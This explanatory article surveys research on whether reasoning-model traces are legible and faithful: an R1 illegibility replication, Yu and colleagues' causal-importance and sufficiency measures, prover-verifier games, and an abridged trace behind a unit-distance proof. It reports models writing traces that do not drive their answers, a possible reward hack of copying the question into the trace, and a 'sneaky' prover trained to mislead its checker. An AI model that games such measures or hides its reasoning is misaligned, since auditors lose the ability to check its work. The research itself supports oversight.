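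Jozdien had run R1 through a hosting company called Targon. The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist repeated the experiment with another host, Novita, and published the results in *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*.

| | Targon (original) | Novita (repeat) |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility score | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Traces scoring 7 or more | 20.3% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

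The remaining answers were partly correct. On the questions that had produced the least legible traces, R1 was wrong 78% of the time when Targon hosted it and 48% when Novita did. The most likely explanation is that Targon was running R1 badly and that this, rather than R1's training, caused much of the gibberish. DeepSeek itself no longer offers R1, so nobody can compare either host with an official version.

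Jozdien found the repeat convincing and agreed that the paper "doesn't substantiate some of its claims". The grader had also given poor scores to some traces that were readable but hard to follow. Jozdien still thinks illegible text could help a model, even if legible text would help it more. In another of the study's tests, with 100 attempts at each of 100 questions, legibility was barely related to correctness overall. Nostalgebraist suspects the gibberish from Targon was useless but did not test whether R1 would have done better without it.

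### Whether the answer depends on the trace

Even a readable trace may not have affected the answer. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) investigate this using two measures in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*.

The first, causal importance, measures how much the answer depends on the trace. The researchers cut the trace short at each token, make the model answer immediately, and record the probability it gives to the answer it originally reached. They use the Jensen–Shannon divergence to compare each of these probabilities with the probability after the full trace, then average the results. With base-2 logarithms, the divergence runs from 0 for identical probabilities to 1 for completely different ones.

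Suppose the model gives its answer a probability of 90% after the full trace. If the probability is also 90% at every earlier cut, the score is 0, because the trace made no difference. If the probability is 10% at the first three of four cuts and 90% at the fourth, the divergences are 0.53, 0.53, 0.53 and 0, and the score is 0.40.

The second measure, sufficiency, tests whether a reader could reach the answer from the trace alone. Software removes the stated answer from the trace and gives the rest to another model, GPT-4o mini, once with the question and once without. The trace scores 1 if GPT-4o mini gives the same answer both times and 0 otherwise. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that this test is lenient, because a trace can pass with steps missing. It can also be too strict, since a trace that refers to "the first row" of a matrix without copying it out may fail even though a person who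 has the question could follow it.

#### What training did to the traces

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, on 40 tasks, including geometry, word sorting and small Sudoku puzzles. During training, causal importance fell on 19 tasks and sufficiency fell on 17. By the end, causal importance was below 0.1 on 18 tasks, which means the model had effectively settled on its answer before writing the trace.

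In an extreme case, Llama 3.2 3B wrote "reasoning process here" as its trace after training on futoshiki, a number puzzle. That phrase was the prompt's placeholder for the model's reasoning.

The researchers suspected that the models didn't need to reason in writing on many of these tasks, so they trained another copy of Qwen2.5-3B to answer directly. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, this copy did about as well as the one that wrote traces (5 percentage points better on average). On tasks where either measure had ended high, the copy that wrote traces did 18 points better.

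Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. On the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems, all three figures rose together:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 11% | 56% |
| Causal importance | 0.23 | 0.51 |
| Sufficiency | 0.23 | 0.42 |

This is encouraging for auditors because it suggests that traces become more informative on problems where the model needs them. However, a stronger model may solve more problems without writing out the steps, so a task that produces an informative trace today might not with the next model. The largest model in the study had only 7 billion parameters. Its traces generally became more sufficient during training, but on some tasks their causal importance was still close to zero.

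#### Two repairs

Yu and colleagues first tried giving the model examples. They chose eight tasks on which both measures had ended near zero and had OpenAI's o3-mini write step-by-step solutions. They then trained Qwen2.5-3B to imitate the reasoning, without the final answers, before reinforcement learning began. The table gives approximate final scores.

| Example solutions | Causal importance | Sufficiency |
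|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | Below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Accuracy levelled off at about 30% without examples and reached 50–63% with larger sets of examples. DeepSeek had worried that imitating existing reasoning would limit what a model could discover. On these tasks, a small model that started from worked solutions was more accurate and easier to check than one that started without them.

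The other repair was to add one of the two measures to the reward. Rewarding either one generally raised both, and final accuracy stayed about the same as with the outcome reward alone. A model could cheat on sufficiency by copying the question into its trace, so the researchers also used a stricter test that deleted any paraphrase of the question, and scores still improved. The extra reward did not reliably help on tasks where the model almost never succeeded at first, because it contains no information about how to solve them.

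### Training models to write checkable solutions

OpenAI researchers had tried to reward legibility two years earlier. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) first trained a model only to answer school arithmetic problems correctly. Its solutions grew longer, solved each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible, though the answers were still correct. People given 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was valid became slower and less accurate as the model's training went on.

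To keep the solutions readable, Kirchner and colleagues set up a game between a large model, the prover, and a much smaller model that checks its work:

1. **Train the checker.** The small model learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using problems with known answers.
2. **Train the prover.** The large model plays one of two roles. In the helpful role, it earns reward for correct solutions that convince the checker. In the sneaky role, it earns reward for incorrect solutions that convince the checker.
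3. **Repeat.** The researchers add solutions from both roles to the checker's training examples and start a new round.

The sneaky role forces the checker to look for real mistakes. Trained only on honest attempts, the checker might have learned to rely on a confident tone or a tidy layout. In a separate experiment without the two roles, the researchers rewarded the prover only for convincing the checker, and people became no better at judging its solutions.

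By the last round of the game, people could judge the helpful prover's solutions as well as they had judged the starting model's, and the prover had become substantially more accurate. But it was still less accurate than the model trained only for correct answers, a gap the researchers call a "legibility tax". People also became worse at spotting the sneaky prover's mistakes, which grew subtler, though this finding comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

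Training worked well when the checker used about a thousandth of the prover's computation. It became unstable when the checker used a ten-thousandth, and when the checker was as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to read. A checker that is too weak may be unable to follow the argument, and one that is too similar to the prover may make mistakes that the prover can easily predict.

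Kirchner and colleagues found a clear loss of accuracy, DeepSeek a slight one, and Yu and colleagues almost none, but the three teams set different requirements. DeepSeek required only a consistent language, and Yu and colleagues used automatic measures without human readers. Kirchner and colleagues trained solutions to withstand comparison with deliberately misleading ones, so their larger loss of accuracy is unsurprising.

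Kirchner and colleagues suggest avoiding the legibility tax by letting one model reason without having to be readable and training a second to turn the result into a readable solution. This would suit mathematics, where readers can check a finished proof without knowing how the model found it. It would be less useful for auditing the first model, because the second model's solution could leave out a shortcut the first one used.

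More recent work also uses weaker models as readers. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) argues that developers should judge a reasoning model partly by how its traces affect weaker models, which may have to supervise it or learn from it. Such tests are much cheaper than human trials. Kirchner and colleagues were surprised that legibility to a small model carried over to people. However, they showed this only for school arithmetic, and research mathematics would be a much harder test.

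### The trace behind the unit distance proof

Some traces show where an idea came from. Alon and colleagues quote a passage from the trace for the unit distance problem. In it, the model wrote that the best arrangements of points can always have algebraic coordinates, but that the degree of those coordinates may be enormous. It wrote that this might be "a source of possible counterexamples" and that "Number fields deserve a closer look." The passage points directly to the main idea of the finished proof, which uses number fields of ever-growing degree. Shankar also identified the paragraph, beginning "Suppose optimistically that", where the model reached the crucial step.

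Other choices are harder to explain from the trace. The model built its towers from cubic fields, although quadratic ones are a little simpler to write down. The only clue Alon and colleagues mention is a line about possible "nuisances" in the quadratic case. Gowers also raises the possibility that much of the real thinking does not appear in the written steps.

Outside readers can see less of the reasoning because OpenAI published only an abridged trace. Smithsonian magazine's *Mathematicians Puzzled Over a Famous Problem for 80 Years* describes it as a "rewritten summary" and notes that the company did not release the model's original output. Shortening a long search can make it look more direct than it was, especially if the editor removes failed attempts. The abridgement makes the published trace weaker evidence of how the model works, but it doesn't affect the theorem, whose proof mathematicians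 checked.

OpenAI could learn more by adapting Yu and colleagues' first measure. It could have the model continue the original trace many times from just before the passage on number fields, and many times from just after it, and compare how often the model finds the proof. If the success rate rose sharply after the passage, writing it probably helped the model find the proof. If the two rates were similar, the model may already have been likely to use number fields before it mentioned them.
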